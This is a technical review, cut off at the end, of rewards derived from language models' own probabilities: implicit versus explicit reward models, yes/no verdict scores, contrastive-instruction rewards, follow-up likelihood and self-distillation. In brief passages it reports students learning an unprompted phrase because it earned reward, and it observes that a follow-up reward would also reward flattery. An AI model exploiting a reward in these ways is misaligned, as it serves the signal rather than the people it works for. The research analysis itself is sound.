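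On new pairs from the training collection, the implicit and explicit models were about even, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On the other collections, the explicit model was ahead in over 90%. Across all tests on unfamiliar data, the implicit models were on average 3 percentage points less accurate, and at worst 7 points. The implicit model sometimes did better. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, the implicit version averaged 60.1% on RewardBench and the explicit version 56.3%. When Lin and colleagues used each kind to choose pairs for further training, the explicit model was the better labeller.

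An intuitive explanation is that an implicit reward model has to learn a harder task. It can raise an answer's score only by making that answer more probable, so it seems to need to learn to write good answers, while an explicit model only has to recognise them, which is often much easier.

Razin and colleagues proved that this reasoning is wrong, at least as an account of ranking accuracy. Their Theorem 1 shows that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by a margin δ even if the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). The proof constructs such a model by multiplying the reference probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β) and rescaling so that all the probabilities sum to one. With β = 0.1 and δ = 1, the factor is about 22,000. If the reference model produces a correct answer once in a trillion attempts,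 the new model ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one but produces a correct answer at most about once in 45 million attempts.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training will produce it. Razin and colleagues tested whether training would, using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on 1,000 ten-point networks, each with a valid and an invalid route. On 200 new networks, the implicit version picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit version 98.0%. When the implicit version had to propose one route for each of the 1,200 networks, none was valid.

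Although this is a single artificial task, it shows that a model can learn to rank without learning to generate. Razin and colleagues accept that the difference between generating and checking may still affect the quality of the chatbot DPO produces. They claim only that this difference doesn't explain why implicit reward models rank answers less accurately.

### Why a paraphrase can lose reward

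Their own explanation concerns how a training step on one pair changes the scores of other answers. To keep the mathematics manageable, they assume that training changes only a model's final layer and leaves its internal representations of text fixed. For an explicit reward model, one step changes the score of a new answer by

η × g × ⟨h(new), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩

Here h is the model's internal representation of a prompt and answer, a long list of numbers. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two lists point in similar directions. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and g is larger when the model currently ranks the training pair wrongly. The score rises if the new answer's representation is more aligned with the chosen answer's than with the rejected answer's. Since these representations reflect meaning, a paraphrase of a chosen answer should gain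 too, even if it shares no words with the original.

For an implicit reward model, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token in the new answer with a token in the training answers. Each inner product now has a coefficient ρ, which depends on the tokens themselves. For token a in the new answer and token b in the chosen one:

ρ = (1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0) − p_train(a) − p_new(b) + Σ p_train(v) × p_new(v)

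p_train gives the next-token probabilities at b's position in the chosen answer, p_new gives those at a's position in the new answer, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. (Terms for the rejected answer have the same form and the opposite sign.)

Suppose that at both positions the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "yes", 0.4 to "sure" and 0.1 to "perhaps", and that the chosen answer has "yes". The sum at the end of the formula is 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42. The coefficient for "yes" is then 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42, so a new answer with "yes" gains probability. The coefficient is −0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48 for "sure" and −0.18 for "perhaps", so the closest synonym loses the most. Probabilities at one position have to sum to one, so raising "yes" lowers other words that would fit there. Similarly, lowering the probability of a rejected word can raise the probability of its synonyms.

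In an even simpler setting, where every training answer is one token long, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward model gives equal scores to any two answers that did not appear in training, however long training lasts. Such ties count as 50% accuracy. An explicit reward model can rank the same pair correctly if its internal representations separate good answers from bad ones in the right way.

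Razin and colleagues showed the effect in a small experiment in which they trained every layer of the models. They used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four agreeing answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", as the chosen ones and four disagreeing answers, such as "My judgement: never", as the rejected ones. They trained four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, then tested the models on paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope".

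Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. On the paraphrases, explicit models again had an accuracy of 1.0, while implicit models had about 0.02. Random guessing would have scored about 0.5, so the implicit models had reversed the preference almost completely. The experiment is deliberately extreme, because the models trained on the same eight stock answers for 50 rounds. It confirms that the reversal can happen, but real preference data contains far more varied wording.

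### Tests on ordinary preference data

For a more realistic test, Razin and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models learned from 2,000 pairs in UltraFeedback, a collection of general questions for which GPT-4 judged the answers. Another learned from 1,000 pairs in RewardMATH, a mathematics collection. The researchers had GPT-4.1 paraphrase UltraFeedback's test answers and translate them into French and Spanish. Average ranking accuracies, in per cent, were:

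| Test pairs | Explicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Implicit, trained on UltraFeedback | Explicit, trained on RewardMATH | Implicit, trained on RewardMATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| UltraFeedback, French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| UltraFeedback, Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
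| RewardBench, mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardBench, code | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit reward models are less robust to changes of wording but do as well or better when the subject changes. The UltraFeedback results support the first part only indirectly. Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of both kinds of model by between 6 and 7 points, while translation lowered it by 9 to 11 points for the explicit models and only about 3 for the implicit ones. The implicit models are less accurate on every version, but most of the gap is already present on the original test answers. Razin and colleagues attribute that gap to wording as well, because new answers always use somewhat different words from the training answers, which is a plausible explanation that the table does not prove.

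The models trained on RewardMATH give stronger evidence. The explicit and implicit models both scored about 97% on new pairs from that collection. On RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%, close to guessing. Razin and colleagues count the switch to RewardBench as a change of wording because the subject is still mathematics, but the two collections may differ in other ways.

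The implicit models' advantage on new subjects comes mostly from RewardBench. After UltraFeedback training, they lead by 22 points on its mathematics pairs and by 8 on its code pairs, but the two kinds of model score about the same on RewardMATH. The mathematics lead may only reflect the fact that the right and wrong solutions have different authors. The code result is harder to dismiss, because the implicit models also lead on the code pairs after RewardMATH training, by almost 14 points. Razin and colleagues leave open why implicit models sometimes generalise better.

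The amount of training data may explain part of the gap on familiar material. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, and their implicit models were at most 2.7 points behind on new pairs from the same collection. Razin and colleagues trained on 2,000 pairs and found a gap of 10.6 points. If implicit models depend on having particular words in their training data, a larger collection should help them more, because it covers more of the vocabulary. But the two studies also used different models and training settings, and neither varied the amount of data to test this.

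Razin and colleagues tested two other possible causes, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. An implicit model scores an answer token by token, while an explicit one usually reads only the representation at the end. They therefore trained an explicit model on the average representation over the whole answer. They also trained an implicit model without subtracting the reference log-likelihood. Neither change removed the pattern, so the subtraction does not seem to be the problem.

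It did matter whether the score came from the answer's own tokens. When Razin and colleagues trained models to classify whether an answer was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward, the results resembled those of explicit reward models. After UltraFeedback training, these models scored 71.4% on the original test answers, compared with 64.6% for the log-ratio, and averaged 66.6% on the paraphrased and translated ones, compared with 60.2%.

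## Asking the model for a verdict

Razin and colleagues needed labelled answers to train their classifiers, but an instruction-tuned model can already answer questions about a text. Garg and colleagues therefore skipped the training and proposed replacing both human labels and trained reward models with the verdict probability.

To get a verdict, the developer puts the answer in the prompt, asks the model to judge it, and takes the score from the next token. Unlike log-likelihood, this score doesn't automatically penalize longer answers, and a correct answer in unusual words need not score lower than a familiar mistake. But the score depends on how the developer words the question.

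### Two logits and a ratio

In an example from Garg and colleagues, the task is to write a function that returns the n-th Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The task states that the tenth number is 55. The correct program returns 0 for n = 0, 1 for n = 1, and otherwise the sum of the two previous numbers. The faulty program is the same except for an extra line that returns 2 for n = 2, which makes its tenth number 89. The prompt asks the model to check that the code is correct, works and meets the requirements, and to answer only "Yes" or "No". The correct program scores 0.67 and the faulty one 0.35.

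To compute the score, Garg and colleagues take the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first output token and divide:

score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No)) = σ(logit of "Yes" − logit of "No")

A score of 0.67 means the logit of "Yes" is about 0.71 higher than that of "No", and a score of 0.35 means it is about 0.62 lower.

The division matters because a model may also give some probability to other openings, such as "The". Suppose that the model gives 0.2 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" after answer A, and 0.3 to each after answer B. The raw probability of "Yes" is higher for B. The normalised scores are 0.67 for A and 0.5 for B, which fits the intuition that A should score higher because "Yes" is twice as likely as "No" after A but only equally likely after B. If both words are very improbable, however, the normalised score may mean little. Garg and colleagues found it essential to steer the models,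 especially the smaller ones, towards starting with "Yes" or "No".

A ranking depends only on the order of the scores. A lenient model that gives 0.95 to good code and 0.90 to bad code would approve both in its written verdicts, but ranking them by its probabilities still puts the good code first.

### Why written ratings tie

Garg and colleagues compare their score with an earlier method from *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), in which the model gives a short justification and a rating out of 5. Under the prompt's rubric, an answer earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and so on up to a fifth for an expert answer with nothing superfluous.

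Across eight instruction-tuned models, average accuracy on RewardBench ranged from 17.4% to 49.8% for the five-point rating and from 59.9% to 78.1% for the verdict probability. The rating did worse than random guessing largely because Garg and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the chosen answer scores strictly higher. A tie therefore counts as a failure, and they note that the models often gave both answers the same rating. A model that ties on 70% of pairs and is right on 80% of the rest would score 24% under this rule, but 59% if ties counted as half a success, as Razin and colleagues count them. Garg and colleagues don't report how often ties occurred, so the size of the distortion is unknown. It must be large in some cases, since Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 1.6% on code.

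Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how ties affect accuracy. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rate single answers from 1 to 9 and first used the most probable rating as the score. The two answers' scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs, and accuracy was 72.2% with ties counted as half correct. Counting ties as failures would lower accuracy to about 55%.

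They then used the mean, which weights each possible rating by its probability, and accuracy rose to 79.3%. On the pairs that had tied, the mean was higher for the better answer 69% of the time, which accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Across four judge models and several ways of asking, the mean did better than the most probable rating in 92 of 120 comparisons.

A small invented example shows where the extra information comes from:

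| Probability of each rating | 3 | 4 | 5 | Most probable | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 4 | 4.2 |
| Answer B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 4 | 3.8 |

*TrustJudge* (2025) proves that the mean can separate answers in this way when the most probable rating cannot. The verdict probability is also a mean, on a scale where "No" is 0 and "Yes" is 1. Garg and colleagues' comparison therefore changes both the question and how the reply is scored. They did not include a five-point prompt scored by its mean, which would have shown how much the yes/no question contributes.

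A finer scale does not reliably prevent ties. When Wang, Zhang and Choi extended the scale from 9 points to 99, GPT-4o's most probable ratings tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17%. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge model rated answers between 0 and 100, with 20 score bins, and gave 67% of pairs identical scores.

Written ratings also vary from one run to the next. In an experiment reported in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated each answer ten times with some randomness in the output, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating for that answer. Some judges' ratings of rejected answers averaged between 7 and 8, which left little room to rate better answers higher.

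Wang, Zhang and Choi found that having a judge write a brief explanation before its rating often made the mean of its rating distribution less accurate. For Llama-3.1-8B on RewardBench, accuracy fell from 79.3% to 72.7%. The explanation tends to commit the model to one line of argument. The model then puts most of the probability on a single rating, so the distribution no longer shows which answers are nearly tied. They used 2024 models and only one reasoning prompt for each way of asking, so the result may not hold for models trained to reason at length.

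### Choosing between two answers

Another way to avoid ties is to show the model both answers and ask which is better. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* tests this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Although the prompt allowed a tie, the model almost always chose one answer, and its choices recovered information that the separate ratings had lost.

The main drawback of pairwise choice is position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once in each order. Suppose a model gives A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, and 40% when B comes first. The model picks whichever answer comes first, so a developer who reads only the written choices sees a tie. Averaging the two probabilities gives A 65%, which shows that the model leans towards A.

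Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama-3.1-8B judge whether the first of two texts was better, the second was better, or they were equal. Combining the model's written choices gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench, while combining its probabilities before making a choice gave 73.1%.

Even with this correction, smaller models often did better when they judged one answer at a time. Without written reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 79.3% with single ratings and 68.6% with pairwise choices, while GPT-4o did slightly better with pairwise choices (90.5% against 88.0%). Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two texts in one prompt requires a more capable judge. They also had GPT-4o rank a whole list of answers at once, and its rankings were accurate but showed the strongest position bias of the list methods they tried.

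Pairwise choices can also contradict each other, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) proposes measuring this by the smallest number of choices that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. It also measures how inconsistent a judge is on a single pair, whether because of position bias or randomness.

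Garg and colleagues avoided pairwise choice in most of their work because of position bias, but they report one comparison for GPT-4o-mini. On RewardBench, the verdict probability averaged 82.6% and pairwise choice averaged 80.9%. They took the pairwise figure from the benchmark's public results. The verdict probability came out ahead only because of the safety category, where it scored 91.7% and pairwise choice scored 78.4%. Over the other three categories, pairwise choice averaged 81.7% and the verdict probability 79.5%. The safety result calls for particular caution because of how they worded their prompts.

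### Supervision through the prompt

The prompt can matter more than the scoring method. Yuan and colleagues tried two five-point prompts on the same model. The model agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs when the prompt asked it to add up points, but on 26.6% when the prompt described five levels of quality and asked it to pick one. Ties alone cannot explain the gap, because the second prompt's ratings correlated negatively with the human rankings.

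The verdict probability is also sensitive to wording. Garg and colleagues use different prompts for chat, code, mathematics and safety, so someone or something must first sort the questions into categories. When they gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts from randomly chosen categories, its average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 77.7% to 58.4%:

| Category | Matching prompt (%) | Mismatched prompt (%) |
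|---|---|---|
| Chat | 78.3 | 73.2 |
| Code | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| Mathematics | 56.2 | 21.5 |
| Safety | 93.2 | 57.9 |

Garg and colleagues had a GPT model write a pool of candidate prompts. They tested each prompt with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on 50 RewardBench examples per category and kept the most accurate. They then reported results on RewardBench, the same benchmark whose labels had helped them choose the prompts.

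The method needs some human labels, but not many. Choosing one prompt from 16, for instance, conveys only four bits of information, whereas a reward model typically learns from thousands of labelled pairs. Those few bits can still be valuable when one prompt works and another reverses the ranking.

Both safety prompts introduce the answer as a refusal and ask whether it is appropriate or follows ethical guidelines. But in 490 of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs, only the chosen answer is a refusal, and the rejected one complies with a harmful request. A model could reply "No" to the rejected answer simply because the prompt mislabels it as a refusal. High accuracy on safety may therefore reflect this hint in the prompt as much as the model's own judgement.

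Generative verifiers rely much more on labels, because they are language models trained on labelled answers to produce correct verdicts. The score is still the probability of a word such as "Yes", so it needs no added output layer, and some versions write out a check of the answer first. The models that Razin and colleagues trained to classify answers are generative verifiers. Yuan and colleagues trained a similar judge, which writes a justification and a rating, on 1,775 example evaluations. A model wrote the evaluations, and the researchers kept only those whose ratings agreed with human rankings. Training on these together with ordinary instruction examples raised the judge's agreement with human rankings from 65.1% to 78.7%. Both methods keep the convenience of a verdict in words, but part of what the judge has learned about quality comes from people.

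### Training on the verdicts

Yuan and colleagues then used the model's own ratings to train it. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written example answers and the evaluation examples. For each new prompt, the model wrote four answers and rated each one three times. The researchers averaged each answer's ratings and paired the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one, discarding the pair if their averages were equal. They ran DPO on 3,964 such pairs, then repeated the procedure with the improved model and 6,942 new pairs.

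On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.9% to 15.4% and then 20.4%. The average answer also more than doubled in length, which Yuan and colleagues acknowledge may have contributed. The model's agreement with human rankings rose too, from 78.7% to 81.7%. These results contradict Garg and colleagues' description of the judging ability in this approach as static.

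Garg and colleagues call their procedure Implicit Preference Optimization. They took 4,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, used a separate classifier to sort them into the four categories, and sampled four answers per prompt. They used the answer with the highest verdict probability as the chosen answer and the one with the lowest as the rejected answer, then ran a single round of DPO. The students were Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B, a base model that they had first tuned on example answers. Each student also acted as its own labeller.

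For comparison, they repeated the training with labels from the five-point rating and from Skywork's eight-billion-parameter reward model. They evaluated the results on 500 examples from each of five benchmarks, covering hard reasoning problems (BBH), school science (ARC-Easy), general knowledge (MMLU), exact instruction-following (IFEval) and overall answer quality (AlpacaEval). The averages were:

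| Labels used for DPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-1B |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 50.8 | 7.8 |
| Five-point rating | 48.0 | 5.9 |
| Verdict probability | 54.4 | 13.2 |
| Trained reward model | 53.1 | 14.9 |

Garg and colleagues give 53.5 as the average for the first row, both in the first version of their paper and in the 2025 proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, but the row's five scores average 50.8, so the table uses that figure. The correction raises their method's gain from less than one point to 3.5 points and changes the effect of the reward model's labels from an apparent slight loss to a gain of 2.3 points.

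More than half of the verdict method's gain on Mistral comes from AlpacaEval, where GPT-4o-mini picked the student's answers over those of an older OpenAI model 78.2% of the time, up from 68.0%. The method's lead over training on the reward model's labels is less certain. The lead is 1.3 points in the average score, about one standard error with this number of questions, and it depends entirely on IFEval. Training on the reward model's labels cut the IFEval score from 40.1 to 31.7, while training on verdicts left it almost unchanged. On the other four benchmarks together, the reward model's labels were slightly ahead.

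The Llama results are harder to interpret. About nine tenths of the improvement comes from ARC-Easy, where the initial tuning on example answers had already lowered the model's score from 32.8 to 22.4. Garg and colleagues suggest that this tuning caused the model to memorise and to repeat itself. Some of the later gain may therefore be the model recovering ability it had lost.

Garg and colleagues ran each experiment with only one random seed and tested only these two students. The training prompts for code and mathematics were also the ones they had selected with RewardBench labels. The result on Mistral is still promising, because a model of seven billion parameters labelled its own answers about as usefully as a reward model of similar size trained for the purpose. The five-point rating may be a better labeller than the table implies, because Yuan and colleagues trained their judge to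 rate answers before running two rounds of DPO.

### Verdicts and likelihoods in the same model

Garg and colleagues call their labels "likelihood-based preferences", but the likelihood is that of the word "Yes". Whether the model's verdicts match the probabilities it assigns to the texts themselves is a separate question, which linguists have studied in detail for grammar.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared the two methods in six models. One test used pairs of sentences such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". For the direct method, they checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. For the prompted method, they asked the model whether each sentence was good English and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", much as Garg and colleagues do for answers. They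 also tested how well the models predict the next word and whether they rate "The archer released the arrow" as more plausible than the same sentence ending in "interview".

Direct measurement was nearly always at least as accurate as prompting. The two scores also became less correlated as the task and the wording of the prompt moved further from next-word prediction. The accuracy comparison is somewhat unfair to yes/no prompts, because the model had to favour "Yes" for the good sentence and "No" for the bad one. A model that always favours "Yes" scores 50% on that test, even if its probability of "Yes" is always higher for the good sentence. The weak correlations are more relevant to verdict probabilities, because Hu and Levy computed them from differences between the two sentences' scores.

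Larger models are better at answering such questions, but their answers still differ from their probabilities. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters. On grammar, direct measurement of probabilities was more accurate than prompting for models below 70 billion parameters, but less accurate for models above that size. Yet the two methods agreed only weakly on individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

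Song and colleagues also tested whether a model's prompted answers reveal anything specific to that model. If a model could report its own probabilities, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model, such as a copy trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. The answers did contain information about grammar, but similar models shared it. The models studied had no special training in reporting on themselves, and other researchers have found signs of self-knowledge after such training.

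A sentence's probability is a reasonable standard for grammar, because the two sentences being compared differ by a word and the better one should usually be more common. It is a much poorer standard for the quality of an answer, since a common misconception can be more probable than the truth. A good verdict must therefore sometimes disagree with log-likelihood, so neither score can replace the other. In Li and colleagues' tests, the endogenous reward did far better on chat than the same model's verdicts, but the verdicts did better when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

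## Changing the context around the answer

The log-ratio reward compares an answer's log-likelihood under two models. Developers can make a similar comparison with one model by changing the prompt around the answer. They can add an instruction, a worked example, an error message or a user's reply, and measure how much the answer's probability changes. They can also measure how much the answer changes the probability of a reply. Each score depends on what the developer puts into the context.

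### Opposite instructions

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, compute an answer's log-likelihood after two opposite instructions. For harmlessness, one asks for a "law-abiding, ethical, inoffensive response" and the other for an "illegal, unethical, toxic response". With p₊ for the first instruction, p₋ for the second, and two answers A and B to a question q, the score is

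R = [log π(A | p₊, q) − log π(A | p₋, q)] − [log π(B | p₊, q) − log π(B | p₋, q)]

A positive R ranks A first. Here is an invented example:

| | Tokens | Log-likelihood after p₊ | Log-likelihood after p₋ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 40 | −60 | −64 | +4 |
| Answer B | 10 | −14 | −13 | −1 |

R is 5, so A ranks first. Plain log-likelihood would put B far ahead under either instruction, mostly because B is shorter.

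The subtraction works because a rare name is about equally improbable after either instruction, so it adds almost nothing to the difference. Only tokens whose probability depends on the instruction affect it much. In an example from Liu, Bai and colleagues, a user writes "I hate my teacher" and the answer begins "That is". As the next word, "not" should be more probable after the ethical instruction, and "good" after the other instruction. Length still matters a little, as it does for the log-ratio between two models.

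If a fair coin decides which of the two instructions the model gets before it writes an answer, the difference is exactly the logarithm of the odds that the answer came from the ethical instruction. A difference of +4 means odds of about 55 to 1. The score estimates which instruction produced a text, so there is less reason to trust it for text that neither produced.

The results fit this reading. Liu, Bai and colleagues measured agreement with human labels on PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of answer pairs about safety, and on new pairs that the models wrote themselves. They also asked models to choose the better answer in words. Agreement, in per cent, was:

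| Method and model | Pairs from the collection | Pairs written by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite instructions, Llama 2 7B | 51.0 | 79.4 |
| Opposite instructions, Llama 2 13B | 53.6 | 80.4 |
| Written choice, Llama 2 7B | 52.2 | 56.8 |
| Written choice, Llama 2 13B | 53.9 | 60.6 |
| Written choice, Llama 2 70B | 62.3 | 66.2 |

The score is about as accurate as guessing on text from other sources. Liu, Bai and colleagues suggest that such texts differ in many ways besides harmlessness, so the two instructions no longer isolate it.

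The high figures on the models' own text may also partly reflect how the pairs were made. For each pair, the model wrote one answer after the ethical instruction and one after the unethical one, so the first answer will usually be safer and R will usually be positive. The researchers don't report how often people would have agreed with a rule that always picked the first answer. But R does add information. When the model wrote both answers after the same prompt, GPT-4 still favoured the first answer more often as R rose. R can also be negative when the ethical instruction produces the worse answer. It was −6.0 for a pair about the easiest way to make someone cry, in which the model suggested telling them you never loved them after the ethical instruction and cutting onions after the unethical one.

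The training method, Direct Large Model Alignment (DLMA), feeds R into a modified form of DPO:

loss = −log σ(gap − 0.2 × R)

The gap is the difference between the two answers' log-ratio rewards. A larger R requires a wider gap, and the researchers limit R to between −40 and 40. But the formula never swaps the two answers, so even the onion pair pushes the student towards the crueller answer. At the start of training, that push has 23% of its maximum strength, compared with 50% in ordinary DPO and almost 100% for a pair with an R of 30.

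GPT-4 rated the DLMA-trained 7B model better than its starting model on 55% of PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and worse on 8%, with ties on the rest. Against a version trained by RLHF on human labels, DLMA won 40% to 38%. With 2,000 test prompts, that lead is about one standard error, so the two were effectively level, which is a good result for a method without human labels. The scores account for only part of DLMA's improvement. It beat a version trained on the same kind of pairs without R by 30% to 17%. Repeating the procedure brought smaller gains, with the second round beating the first by 33% to 23% and the third beating the second by 21% to 18%.

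Swapping the two instructions reverses the sign of R for every pair, so the same model, with no further training, would rank toxic answers first. R therefore shows that the model has learned what people mean by "ethical" and "toxic", but the developer chooses which kind of answer gets the higher score.

### Likely replies from a user

*Follow-up Likelihood as Reward* leaves the answer in the prompt and scores the likelihood of replies a user might write next. Unlike a verdict prompt, it does not ask the model to judge the answer. *Aligning Language Models Using Follow-up Likelihood as Reward Signal* (2024) introduced the method on the theory that instruction-tuned models were trained on many conversations and should give thanks a higher probability after a helpful answer and complaints a higher probability after a poor one.

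The researchers divided helpfulness into understanding, engagingness and instruction-following. For each category they wrote ten approving replies, such as "That makes perfect sense!", and ten disapproving ones, such as "You didn't adhere to my instructions." The score for a category is

average log π(approving reply | x, y) − average log π(disapproving reply | x, y)

and the final score is the mean over the three categories. If the approving replies average −8 after one answer and the disapproving ones −11, that answer scores 3. An answer with averages of −9 and −10 scores 1. The same 60 replies follow every answer, so their own length and commonness cancel when two answers are compared. The answer's tokens never enter the sum, which removes the direct penalty for long answers.

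Both kinds of reply were necessary. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, average ranking accuracy was 66.4% for the full score, but 54.7% with only approving replies and 57.5% with only disapproving ones. One possible reason is that some answers make any short comment more probable, whether friendly or not.

Those averages cover eight collections of 358 to 18,409 answer pairs each, including RewardBench's two chat sections, MT-Bench, AlpacaFarm and the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF data. The researchers also measured the correlation between score and quality rating on four collections of individually rated answers (FLASK, HelpSteer, Feedback Bench and MT-Bench's ratings). A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear match.

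| Score | Pairs: average accuracy (%) | Ratings: average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.3 | 0.11 |
| Likely replies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 66.4 | 0.43 |
| The same, fine-tuned on written feedback | 71.0 | 0.58 |
| Likely replies, Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 63.6 | 0.32 |
| The same, fine-tuned on written feedback | 70.0 | 0.58 |
| Starling-RM-7B-alpha, a trained reward model | 69.3 | 0.49 |
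| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, a trained reward model | 76.3 | 0.50 |

Changing what the model predicts therefore raised Llama's score about 10 points above log-likelihood, with no training. The researchers say the method matches strong reward models, which is fair for some of them but not for ArmoRM. ArmoRM's average leaves out HH-RLHF because ArmoRM was trained on that data. On the remaining seven collections, Llama's untuned score averages 67.5%, almost 9 points below ArmoRM's.

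For the fine-tuned versions, the researchers had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite 100,000 critiques from UltraFeedback as first-person user reactions, then trained the model to produce them. This training improved accuracy on most collections, but Llama's accuracy on RewardBench's Chat Hard section fell from 63.2% to 55.9%. Using the critiques also brings back some of the outside supervision that the original method avoids.

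The researchers then used the score to choose pairs for DPO. Llama's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 28.7% to 33.2% when it labelled its own answers. Qwen's fell from 29.7% to 28.8% with its own labels, and rose to 34.3% only when the fine-tuned Llama did the labelling. With another set of prompts, Llama reached 32.6% using its own labels and 41.4% using ArmoRM's.

The score is a forecast of someone else's reaction. It is closer to human approval than a text's frequency is, and it may be exactly what a developer wants for training a chatbot. But users also thank chatbots for flattery and confident mistakes, so a model that predicts users well will predict thanks for those answers too.

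### A model that teaches itself

In self-distillation, one model plays both labeller and student. The labeller sees extra information, such as a solution or an error message, and the student learns to match the labeller's token probabilities without seeing it. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, show that this amounts to training on an implicit reward. For a prompt x, an answer y and a demonstration c:

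r(x, y, c) = log π(y | x, c) − log π(y | x)

Shenfeld and colleagues start from the RLHF objective, with the current model as the reference. As in the derivation of DPO, the reward is proportional to the log-ratio of the ideal next model's probabilities to the current model's, apart from a constant. Nobody has the ideal next model, so they assume that the current model with a demonstration in its prompt approximates it well. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so each token gets its own reward.

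They checked this assumption with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ToolAlpaca, where the model must choose the right software tool for a request. The model solved 42% of the tasks without a demonstration and 100% with one. The demonstration answers the same request, which makes the perfect score less impressive, but the researchers also read 50 of the model's reasoning traces and found them all valid. The demonstration also shifted the model's output less than ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations did (a KL divergence of 0.68 against 1.26). The approach depends on how well a model uses examples. On science questions, the student scored lower than a model trained with ordinary fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points higher at 7 billion and 7 points higher at 14 billion.

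As a side effect, some students began their answers with phrases such as "Based on the text...", although they had been given no text. The labeller assigned these phrases a high probability, so they earned a reward. Ignoring the first few tokens during training largely fixed this.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) presents Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which uses the same log-ratio to find errors in an attempt the model has already made. In one example, Qwen3-8B writes a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, most of the code stays about as probable as before, but the tokens that extend the range to n become less probable. If a token's probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1, its reward would be log(0.1 / 0.9), or about −2.2.

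The usual alternative, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts and gives every token in an attempt the same credit, based on how far the attempt's reward is above or below the group average. SDPO can penalize one line of a program without penalizing the rest. Hübotter and colleagues report 48.8% for SDPO and 41.2% for GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming problems. On science questions and tool use, they report averages of 70.2% for SDPO and 66.6% for GRPO.

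Much of the useful information comes from outside the model. The labeller's context includes error messages from running the code and, where one exists, an earlier attempt that passed the tests. In a shorter run, students reached 39.9% with only the error messages, 42.6% with only a successful attempt, and 48.3% with both. The model's own contribution is working out which tokens to blame, but the tests determine what counts as correct.

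### Testing whether the extra context helps

Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, noticed that the LiveCodeBench experiment trained and tested on the same problems, holding back only some of the test cases. They repeated it with separate training and test problems. After 200 steps, accuracy on the unseen problems had changed by this many points:

| Model | SDPO | GRPO |
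|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −2.5 | +3.7 |
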